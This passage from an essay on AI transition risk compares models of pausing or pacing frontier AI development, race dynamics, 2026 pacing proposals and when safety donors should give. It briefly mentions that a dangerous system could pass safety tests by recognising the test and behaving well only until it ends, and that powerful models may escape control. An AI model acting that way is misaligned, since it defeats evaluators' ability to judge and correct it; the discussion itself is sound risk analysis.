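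The advice to hurry depends heavily on his overstated mortality hazard. With the actual death rate, his formulas no longer favour hurrying in the 50 percent case, and the best pause lengthens to a little under two years. They still favour hurrying if a launch today would carry a risk of only 20 percent. The case for pausing is therefore stronger than the case for hurrying before the pause.

On the impersonal view, the pause should be far longer. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and research removes only 2 percent of the remaining transition risk each year, it is still worth waiting until the transition risk falls to about 5 percent. On the schedule in the table, that would take about 65 years after the system exists.

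Waiting could also become more dangerous, because AI systems just short of superintelligence might help people make new biological weapons or start a war. When Bostrom doubles the death rate during the pause, the best pause in the 95 percent case falls from five years to 1.3. In the 50 percent case it stays at 1.3 years, because the early safety gains still justify waiting that long.

### Launching when the tests allow it

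These plans assume that developers know how dangerous their system is. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that the system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment.

Even one such test is informative. The average risk starts at 50 percent and falls to 40 percent by the first test, about two months later. Developers should then lower their estimate to 24 percent if the system passes or raise it to 64 percent if it fails. They then decide whether to launch or keep working.

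On the five-year schedule above, a system that starts with a 1 percent risk waits 1.1 years on average, one that starts at 50 percent waits 3.1, and one that starts at 99 percent waits 5.5. Developers who knew the risk was only 1 percent would launch at once, so in the first case the delay comes entirely from their uncertainty. The tests in the model are also infrequent, with the second after about seven months and the third after about twenty. More frequent tests could let a safe system launch sooner.

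Real tests could be less reliable, because a dangerous system would pass if it recognised that it was being tested and behaved well only until the test ended. Bostrom also stresses that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless, and people may then refuse another when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI into military projects with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. If chips and algorithms keep improving while large training runs stop, companies could leap to much more powerful systems once the pause ends. A short pause could also become a permanent ban.

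The dangers of a pause depend on who starts it. A company that is ahead can spend its lead on safety without any new law, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom thinks the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead. A government can impose a longer pause, though it may also create paperwork that does nothing for safety. An international ban could cover military projects too. If it is tightly enforced, it may never end, and if it isn't, AI development may continue only in the least cooperative countries.

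A more limited agreement might avoid some of these problems. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centers were idle.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

In Bostrom's schedule, safety progress happens while people wait. In the model Gan uses, most of it requires a company's computing power, which doubles every six months. The company uses 50 percent of that power for capability research (making AI more powerful), 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything.

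Danger comes from two sources. Every month in which people use a powerful model brings a chance that it escapes control. Every advance to a stronger model brings a further chance, however slowly the company makes it. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by the same proportion:

*danger in a month = (danger of the current model + danger per advance × advances that month) × e^(−S)*

Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger.

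In an invented example, ten advances remain, each advance adds 2 points of danger, and each month adds half a point. At one advance a month, the total is 25 points. At one every two months, it is 30, because the company takes the same steps but spends ten more months exposed to its models. If safety research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining danger every month, the faster path totals about 17 points and the slower one about 14. Slowing down makes AI safer in this example only because researchers use the extra time to reduce the danger.

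So the most important quantity is safety productivity, how much transition risk a given amount of safety work removes. Nobody has measured it. The 8.3 percent is Gan's figure for a month of research at the usual 5 percent share. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent, treating that regulation as a 12-month pause.

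### Learning first

Gan considers a regulator who promises that the combined danger from the three leading companies will never exceed about 5 percent a month. The regulator also promises that no advance will come more than a year late, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake these companies.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all the computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the one-year delay. If safety productivity is less than 57 percent of the assumed value, no policy can fulfill both promises.

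One policy is for the company to put all its computing power into safety research for a year and develop AI only afterwards. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original path of development with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent and keep the rest in safety research. If safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If it is as productive as assumed, the chance is 2 percent.

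Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety productivity was no lower than assumed, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. Customers would then lose about 4 percent over five years, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent. Better evidence about safety productivity would therefore be valuable, because it would show how much delay is needed.

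The company in Gan's model does most of its waiting at the beginning, whereas Bostrom wants to wait near the end, because they make different assumptions about early safety research. In Gan's main scenario, everything researchers learn from weak models also protects against strong ones. When Gan instead supposes that half of this knowledge becomes useless and that stronger models make research three times as productive, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to about month nine. Starting then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for starting immediately. An immediate pause already lowers the risk by 45 percentage points compared with no pause, and the better timing lowers it by only three more.

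If safety research achieves nothing, a steady slowdown that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by nearly five points, because the company resumes with more computing power and passes through the most dangerous stage faster. Bostrom fears this kind of sudden leap, and it reduces the risk here only because Gan assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one.

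All these percentages come from a scenario with assumed risks and are not forecasts. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, far below 75 percent. A lower starting risk does not change how productive safety research has to be, as long as the regulator lowers the monthly limit in proportion.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

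A company can also do more safety research without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same model to ask what safety can gain if customers lose only 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

Raising safety research's share of computing power from 5 percent to about 15 percent for the whole period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 58 percent. Using the same total amount mainly at the start, when safety research gets more than a third of the computing power, cuts it to 51 percent. Safety knowledge gained early helps for the rest of the period, and customers lose less early on because the models they use are weaker. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, concentrating safety research at the start cuts it to 14 percent.

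The company could instead take computing power from capability research. Each unit then removes about 25 percent more danger, because slower progress also gives researchers more time. But customers wait longer for better models, and for the computing power that companies can release once development ends. With this budget, Gan calculates that taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less than the alternative when that research uses more than 64 percent of the total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that its capability research may exceed this threshold. At least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to purposes other than paying customers, although that share includes free users and some safety work.

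Safety research that also advances AI makes such rules harder to set. Gan compares thirteen assumptions about how safety research works. If safety research has no effect on capability, risk is at most 0.15 percentage points higher under a regulator who fixes the shares in advance than under one who knows which assumption is true. If it speeds up AI, the difference can reach 5.9 points. The same safety work then costs customers less, so a fully informed regulator would have required more of it. Regulators would also have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so companies could count capability research as safety.

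### When rivals slow down too

A company that slows down may just hand its lead to a competitor. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down anyway. In the model, each company can develop AI at any speed from zero to one, and safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, between those limits. There is no danger while the more advanced company's AI stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and it becomes more likely as the AI gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

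The outcome depends on how fast a company's profits grow with its own capability (α), how fast they shrink with its rival's (β), and how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger as a single rate of disaster, λ:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, a situation in which neither company gains by changing course alone. Lasting restraint is not.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both possible.
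- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and an unconditional race is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at 90 percent of the maximum speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because a company gives up less growth by keeping pace with safety.

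Between the two limits, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader is safe for a while but loses its lead and then has to race again, so it ends up with 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival would instead slow down after catching up, the leader's slowdown could lead to lasting safety. Above the upper limit, racing is so dangerous that the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

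Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide new capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint may last only if the delay before release is short. The model leaves out companies' concern for human life, which would make them more willing to slow down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In its model, three companies compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. If they race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule that served their joint interests, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down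 only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

The companies race for two reasons: each wants the prize, and each ignores the losses its speed imposes on the others. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each company take account of all the danger it creates closes less of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent. However, Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so its importance partly results from that choice. The paper also uses the same model of AI development as Gan's other two papers, so it does not independently confirm their results.

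### The pacing proposals of 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to slow the leading American companies. Gan tested versions of them under ten different assumptions about safety research:

| Proposal | The AI Futures Project's example | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
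| A temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | Falls by 21 to 68 points if capability research's share goes to safety research |
| Using only older models for AI research | Models nine months old | Between a rise of 12 points and a fall of 36 |
| A monthly limit on risk | 1% per company | Between a rise of 24 points and a fall of 74 |

The first two rules lower risk under every assumption because they move computing power into safety research early. The other two mostly slow development near the end, when waiting can add more risk than research removes.

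Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined the call for a slower pace in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Gan reports that he argued slower gains in capability could give researchers a year or two more for alignment, testing and research into what happens inside models. He also thought researchers could make much more progress on safety with current models than they could a few years earlier. If so, an extra month now does more for safety than it once did, but a regulator still can't tell from this how much it does.

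Fudenberg and Koh write that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back international work on the tools for pacing AI. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

On 29 September, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the first formal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed or include penalties. Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before, because each still gains as much from speeding up. However, the audits could lower risk if they lead to more safety work.

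In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate is plausible because the delay doesn't stop Anthropic's smaller-scale research or its rivals' work.

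In Gan's first scenario, if the whole industry stopped advancing for six weeks at the start of the 18 months while safety research continued, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 71. A delay of two and a half days would lower it by about a quarter of a point, saving about 20 million expected lives, while about 425,000 people would die in that time. By McAleese's much lower estimate of safety productivity, the extra research would save only about 550,000 expected lives, so the delay would bring little net benefit to people now alive.

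Those figures leave out whatever Anthropic learns about its own model during the six weeks, and any effect on its rivals. If other companies took the delay as a sign that Anthropic would keep slowing down if they did too, the delay could help start the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe. A fixed-length delay that no other company copies is closer to their example of the leader that slows down and then has to race again.

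Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. The AI Futures Project's rule about older models is similar, but its lag is nine months. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That protects the public, but if Anthropic keeps using unreleased models, its rivals will know less about what it has built and have more reason to fear falling behind. It could reduce that fear by publishing what its internal models can do, or by letting outsiders check.

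## Should the money be spent now or saved for later?

If the earlier estimate is right, a donor who gives $1 million to AI safety this year cuts the transition risk by about one chance in 128,000. The donor could instead invest the money and give away a larger sum later, which might do more good because researchers will know more about the systems that matter. But the later gift might also do less good, because the best projects may be gone and other donors may have arrived with billions, and it will do none if the Singularity comes first.

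### A gift today or a gift later

Count the good that a gift does today as 1. The same money, saved and given later, then does

*R × K × O × P / M*

R is the growth of the investment, and K is how much more each dollar achieves once the donor knows more. O is the share of good opportunities still open, and P is the chance that the donor still gives, and does so in time. M is the growth in everyone else's annual giving to the same cause. Dividing by M follows from the earlier assumption that each doubling of safety spending removes the same amount of risk. Under that assumption, another dollar does a third as much good when the field is three times as large.

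These illustrative values are for one donor who expects the Singularity in 3 years and another who expects it in 20:

| | Arrival in 3 years, gift after 2 | Arrival in 20 years, gift after 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the money (R) | 2 | 2 |
| Better knowledge (K) | 1.5 | 5 |
| Opportunities still open (O) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the gift comes in time (P) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Growth of other giving (M) | 3 | 3 |
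| Good done, compared with giving now | 0.56 | 1.87 |

Giving now does almost twice as much good as saving in the first case, and just over half as much in the second. Money doubles in 15 years at an ordinary return of 4.7 percent a year. Doubling in two years requires 41 percent, so the first column already assumes that the donor buys something like AI shares and does well.

Even in the first case, saving would be better if other giving grew by less than about 70 percent over the two years. In the second case, giving now would be better only if other giving grew more than 5.6-fold. By the figures in Manifund's bulletin, outside funding for safety more than tripled between 2025 and 2026 alone.

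Most donors don't know which column applies to them. A dollar given today does more good if arrival is near, because it is better targeted. If well-informed money does equal good shortly before arrival in both cases, the values of K imply that today's dollar does about 3.3 times as much good in the early case as in the late one. The donor should then give now if the chance of early arrival is above about 37 percent. An even chance of each therefore favours giving now, although it may seem to favour saving. Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is above the 37 percent threshold, and Erdil's is below it.

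For a safety gift, the comparison comes out the same on the impersonal and the person-affecting view, since both gifts affect the same event.

### Patient philanthropy

*How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) is an interview with Philip Trammell, the economist who has done most to develop the case for waiting. He argues that donors should often invest their money and let it grow, so that people in the future, who will know more, can choose how to spend it.

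Growth alone is not a good enough reason, because the recipients usually get richer too and each dollar then helps them less. Economists often write the interest rate as

*r = δ + η × g*

where δ is people's impatience, g is economic growth, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer. An invested gift grows at r, while the good that each dollar does shrinks at η × g, so the good that the whole gift can do grows at δ. In other words, a donor who doesn't care when people benefit gains from everyone else's impatience. If r is 5 percent and δ is 2 percent, a gift to poor people does about 2.6 times as much good after 50 years. After three years it does only 6 percent more, so this argument means little to anyone who expects the Singularity that soon.

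*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) argues that a patient donor has to consider how the timing of a gift changes what less patient funders do. If the patient donor pays for a project now, the others can spend their money elsewhere or keep it. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models this interaction and finds that, in the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient funders spend nothing later.

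A similar division could arise among safety funders who care equally about the future but disagree about when the Singularity will happen. Those who expect it by 2029 would spend first, while those who expect it in 2045 would hold money back. This would make sense for the field as a whole, even if neither group intended it.

The argument is harder to apply to existential risk than to poverty. Incomes rise fairly steadily and economists can measure them, but nobody has a record of what it costs to reduce the risk by a percentage point. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that no simple model or empirical finding exists for this. The cost could fall as researchers learn more, or rise without limit once a dangerous system is running.

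### Saving for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill argues for waiting, but his argument doesn't require waiting decades. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson, he says a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because the market hasn't priced in transformative AI. He would spend most of the money while AI is rapidly speeding up research, rather than treat the arrival of human-level AI as a deadline.

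He expects a dollar to buy much more by then. Charities now grow slowly because they struggle to hire good people, but AI systems that can replace human workers would remove that limit. A donor could direct thousands of AI researchers to work on biodefence, computer security, the inner workings of AI models, or neglected subjects such as population ethics. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might get exceptional value for their money for a while.

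The investment returns are the least certain part of the case for saving. A tenfold gain by the end of 2029 would require an investment to more than double in value every year. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, so a hundredfold gain would make it worth $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. That could happen only if AI had already made the economy far larger.

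MacAskill acknowledges several other difficulties with waiting. Donors' values may change while they wait, so he suggests irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a constitution. Giving may also depend on lessons that people can learn only by trying one thing after another in the real world, which no number of AI researchers could speed up. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, partly because a small gift can go entirely to the best projects available this year, while a billionaire would soon run out of such projects to fund.

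Carol N replied to MacAskill on behalf of Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (August 2026). MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give away 5 percent of their present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks 30 to 50 percent would be better, mainly because future donors already own AI shares. If those shares rise tenfold, so does the money competing with the donor's own.

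Carol N imagines a donor with $1 billion, enough to provide half of this year's funding, who waits until the money has grown to $10 billion. By then, the $100 billion a year that other people would give has also grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, so the donor's share has shrunk from half to about 1 percent. Giving now doubles spending, while giving later achieves only about a seventieth of a doubling. If each doubling does equal good, waiting therefore does about a seventieth as much good. For waiting to do as much good as giving now, a doubling during the intelligence explosion would have to remove about 70 times as much risk as a doubling today. If a doubling today removes one percentage point, that would be 70 percentage points, which is more than most people's estimate of the entire transition risk.

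In the example, though, the donor's money and other people's AI shares both grow tenfold, so their relative wealth stays the same. The donor loses influence only because of the $100 billion a year that nobody is giving yet. If little of that money ever reached safety work, waiting would not reduce the donor's influence, and MacAskill's cheap AI researchers could make saving the better choice.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected that by the time MacAskill wants to spend the money, either humanity will already have lost or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. Carol N attributed the disagreement to their different goals. MacAskill cares at least as much about how good the future is as about survival, and donors may see better how to improve it once the explosion has begun. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction has much less reason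 to wait. Even for MacAskill's goal, Carol N would rather spend money while humans still have power than give AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars and ask them to solve alignment.

It is also unclear whether money will still be useful. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) started a discussion in which Caleb Maresca argued that capital would become more important if AI replaced most human labour, because billions of people without savings might need help. Jackson Wagner expected a transition period in which donors could see more clearly what mattered but would have far more competition. Both possibilities favour keeping some money in reserve, but neither requires a donor to save 95 percent.

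### The money that is already on its way

The answer depends partly on how much other money will arrive, and the Anthropic listing offers some evidence. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that TechCrunch estimated the company's charitable commitments at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, the commitments were worth about $144 billion. Roughly half is in a Public Benefit Fund that the company owns, and the rest is shares that employees have pledged and shares that Anthropic will add to match them, up to three for one.

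The seven co-founders have separately pledged, without legal obligation, to give away 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Future giving also depends closely on the price of AI shares. A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had used the latest private price and valued the pledges 30 percent lower.

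Very little of this has reached anyone. The fund has no timetable for giving. Most employees have to wait up to 180 days to sell or give away their shares, and the founders up to a year for most of theirs. Some could sell before the listing, however. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that a sale early in 2026 let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Many employees put their gifts into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that can hold the money indefinitely. Anthropic itself has committed $200 million to work on AI and jobs, $150 million to a fellowship programme and $50 million to San Francisco Bay Area charities, of which the first $500,000 has gone out. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

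OpenAI's foundation could add more. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) valued the foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May. Adding the Anthropic promises, valued at the offer price, brings the total to roughly $470 billion.

It is uncertain how fast donors will give the money away. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* contrasts Ransohoff's assumption of around 10 percent a year with the 1 or 1.5 percent that wealthy people gave in earlier waves of philanthropy. If a tenth of the giving goes to AI safety, the 10 percent rate would add about $4.7 billion to the field's present $1.85 billion, making it three and a half times as large. At 1 to 1.5 percent, the field would grow by only 25 to 40 percent. In the first column of the earlier table, the faster rate favours giving now and the slower rate favours saving.

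History and the terms of the pledges support the lower figure. Safety charities also learned from the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that promised money may never come. On the other hand, employees receive the company's match only on shares they have pledged to give, and many AI donors think they have little time. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, as saying the organization wants "to spend faster in response to these trends".

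Charities may also be unable to use so much money at once. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow and has arranged a larger supply of the mobile phones its recipients need. Safety organisations are similarly limited by the supply of trained researchers. These limits support Carol N's other main argument, that gifts made now create opportunities for later ones, because organisations need time to learn what works and earn trust.

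MacAskill largely agrees. He says it will often look best to spend now in ways that let donors give more effectively later. Carol N thinks most ordinary grants already do this. That is true of a grant that starts a research group, but much less so of one that pays for a single experiment on a model that will be obsolete in a year.

### Which work should come first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked the same question about people's working hours and argued that the answer depends on the type of work.

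The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so early researchers may work on the wrong risk, or the wrong part of the right one, or solve a problem that others would have solved later anyway with better tools. He thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

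Other work is worth more when it comes early. Correcting a movement's course early helps more because fewer people continue in the wrong direction. Skills and efficient organisations are useful in every later year. Recruiting people who recruit others can produce exponential growth, and Ord thought an hour spent on this could yield a hundred hours later. At a growth rate of 20 percent a year, that hundredfold return takes about 25 years, which was roughly how long researchers then expected it to take to reach human-level AI. Over three years, an hour yields only 1.7 hours.

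Ord's last reason for starting early is "serial depth", meaning that some research has to go through stages in order, however many people work on it, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. He was least sure how much this reason matters, since examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

In 2014, Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on steering and building the field, and turn to specific risks after that. He thought some early technical work would still be useful, to find out whether the danger was real and to make the subject respectable. The Singularity Institute's early work fits this pattern, since it helped mainly by drawing people into the field. Ord's reasoning favours direct work on actual systems if the Singularity is now three years away, but much of his 2014 advice still applies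 if it is 20 years away. His later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody should be confident about the date, and that people who want the transition to go well should plan a portfolio of work that takes this uncertainty into account.

In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model of how quickly safety funders as a group should spend. It tracks the funders' stocks of money, research and influence. It also allows for a "fire alarm", an event that convinces funders that advanced AI is close. After the alarm, they can spend everything they have left, and each dollar may achieve more. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent.

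Trammell then found a flaw in how the model handled spending after the alarm. Cook said he had not recomputed the results but hoped to publish a corrected version. By 2025 he was relying on a simpler argument, that donors should give faster because superintelligence would most likely leave humans dead or without power, and money might mean little even if it went well.

The percentages in the 2026 dispute can serve as a rough successor. If a donor gives a constant share of what is left each year until the end of 2029, MacAskill's 5 percent comes to about 1.5 percent a year, and Carol N's 30 to 50 percent to between 10 and 18 percent. Only Carol N's range falls within Cook and Corlouer's.

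### AI shares as a hedge

AI shares can be a good investment for donors who save, even if the shares return no more on average than other assets. They will probably rise most if the Singularity is near, which is also when a dollar spent on safety does the most good.

Suppose near and distant arrival are equally likely, and a dollar does three times as much good if arrival is near. Cash keeps its value either way. AI shares grow to 1.6 times their value if arrival is near and fall to 0.4 times if it is distant, so their average return is also zero. A dollar held in cash then does 2 units of good on average, and a dollar held in AI shares does 2.6.

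But this leaves out other donors, and most of the new ones hold AI shares. If their giving also rises to 1.6 times its present level or falls to 0.4, each dollar does less good in the first case and more in the second. Cash then does about 2.2 units of good, compared with 2 for AI shares. A donor whose wealth doesn't come from AI may therefore do better with other assets, so that safety research still has money if AI shares crash and the Singularity turns out to be decades away. Anthropic's employees have even more reason to sell some of their shares once they can.

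The hedge is more attractive for individuals saving for themselves. A worker who loses a job to AI would be glad to own part of the companies that replaced them, provided property rights survive.

Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI speeds up the problem. Buying existing shares gives the company no new money, although a higher share price makes it easier to raise more. Buying new shares funds the company directly, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing. Even if all of a $1 million purchase went into faster AI research, the earlier estimates imply that a gift of less than $1,000 to safety would make up for the safety research lost.

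Conflicts of interest are a more serious drawback. A law that slowed AI down would probably lower the price of AI shares. A foundation that holds those shares might therefore hesitate to fund campaigns for such a law, because it would lose money if they succeeded.

### How long each target takes

Safety work may go fastest once researchers have a capable system to study, as in Bostrom's schedule. That favours saving money for that period, but training researchers, building tests and agreeing on access to the system have to happen beforehand. Some problems also need laws and institutions, which take years. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people cannot leave all such problems to future AI systems, because an explosion would force hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Its examples include new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships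 that rely on AI.

Pandemic defences and other arrival spending protect civilisation only once they are ready. One reader of Carol N's post, Denkenberger, pointed out that preparing for a nuclear winter requires testing how crops grow in such conditions and building pilot food factories. He wants this done well before human-level AI, because he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply as it gets close. A stockpile bought today also covers every year until the Singularity, including the 15 years the money might otherwise spend in savings.

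The deadline for survival spending is the person's own death, which may come long before the Singularity. An 85-year-old man who saves $250,000 for three years before arranging his preservation has a 28 percent chance of dying first. For a 30-year-old man the chance is only 0.7 percent, but he also has a reason to act early, since an insurer may refuse him once he is ill. He can sign the contract now and let the insurance pay decades later. High blood pressure, by contrast, does more damage each year it goes untreated. Longevity research usually needs the longest lead time. A drug that takes ten years to develop helps nobody reach a Singularity in 2029, though it may save many of those who would otherwise die before one in 2046.

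Spending on speed can also come too late. Suppose a data center takes two years to build and its chips last for five. If the Singularity is three years away, only the first of those five years of computing can bring it forward. A power plant that takes six years to build can't bring it forward, though it may be very useful afterwards. If the Singularity is 20 years away, both will be finished in time, but the first chips will wear out 13 years before it comes, and after that only the discoveries and profits they produced can make a difference. As the Singularity gets closer, a donor who wants speed can do little except rent existing computing power, which mostly takes it away from someone else.
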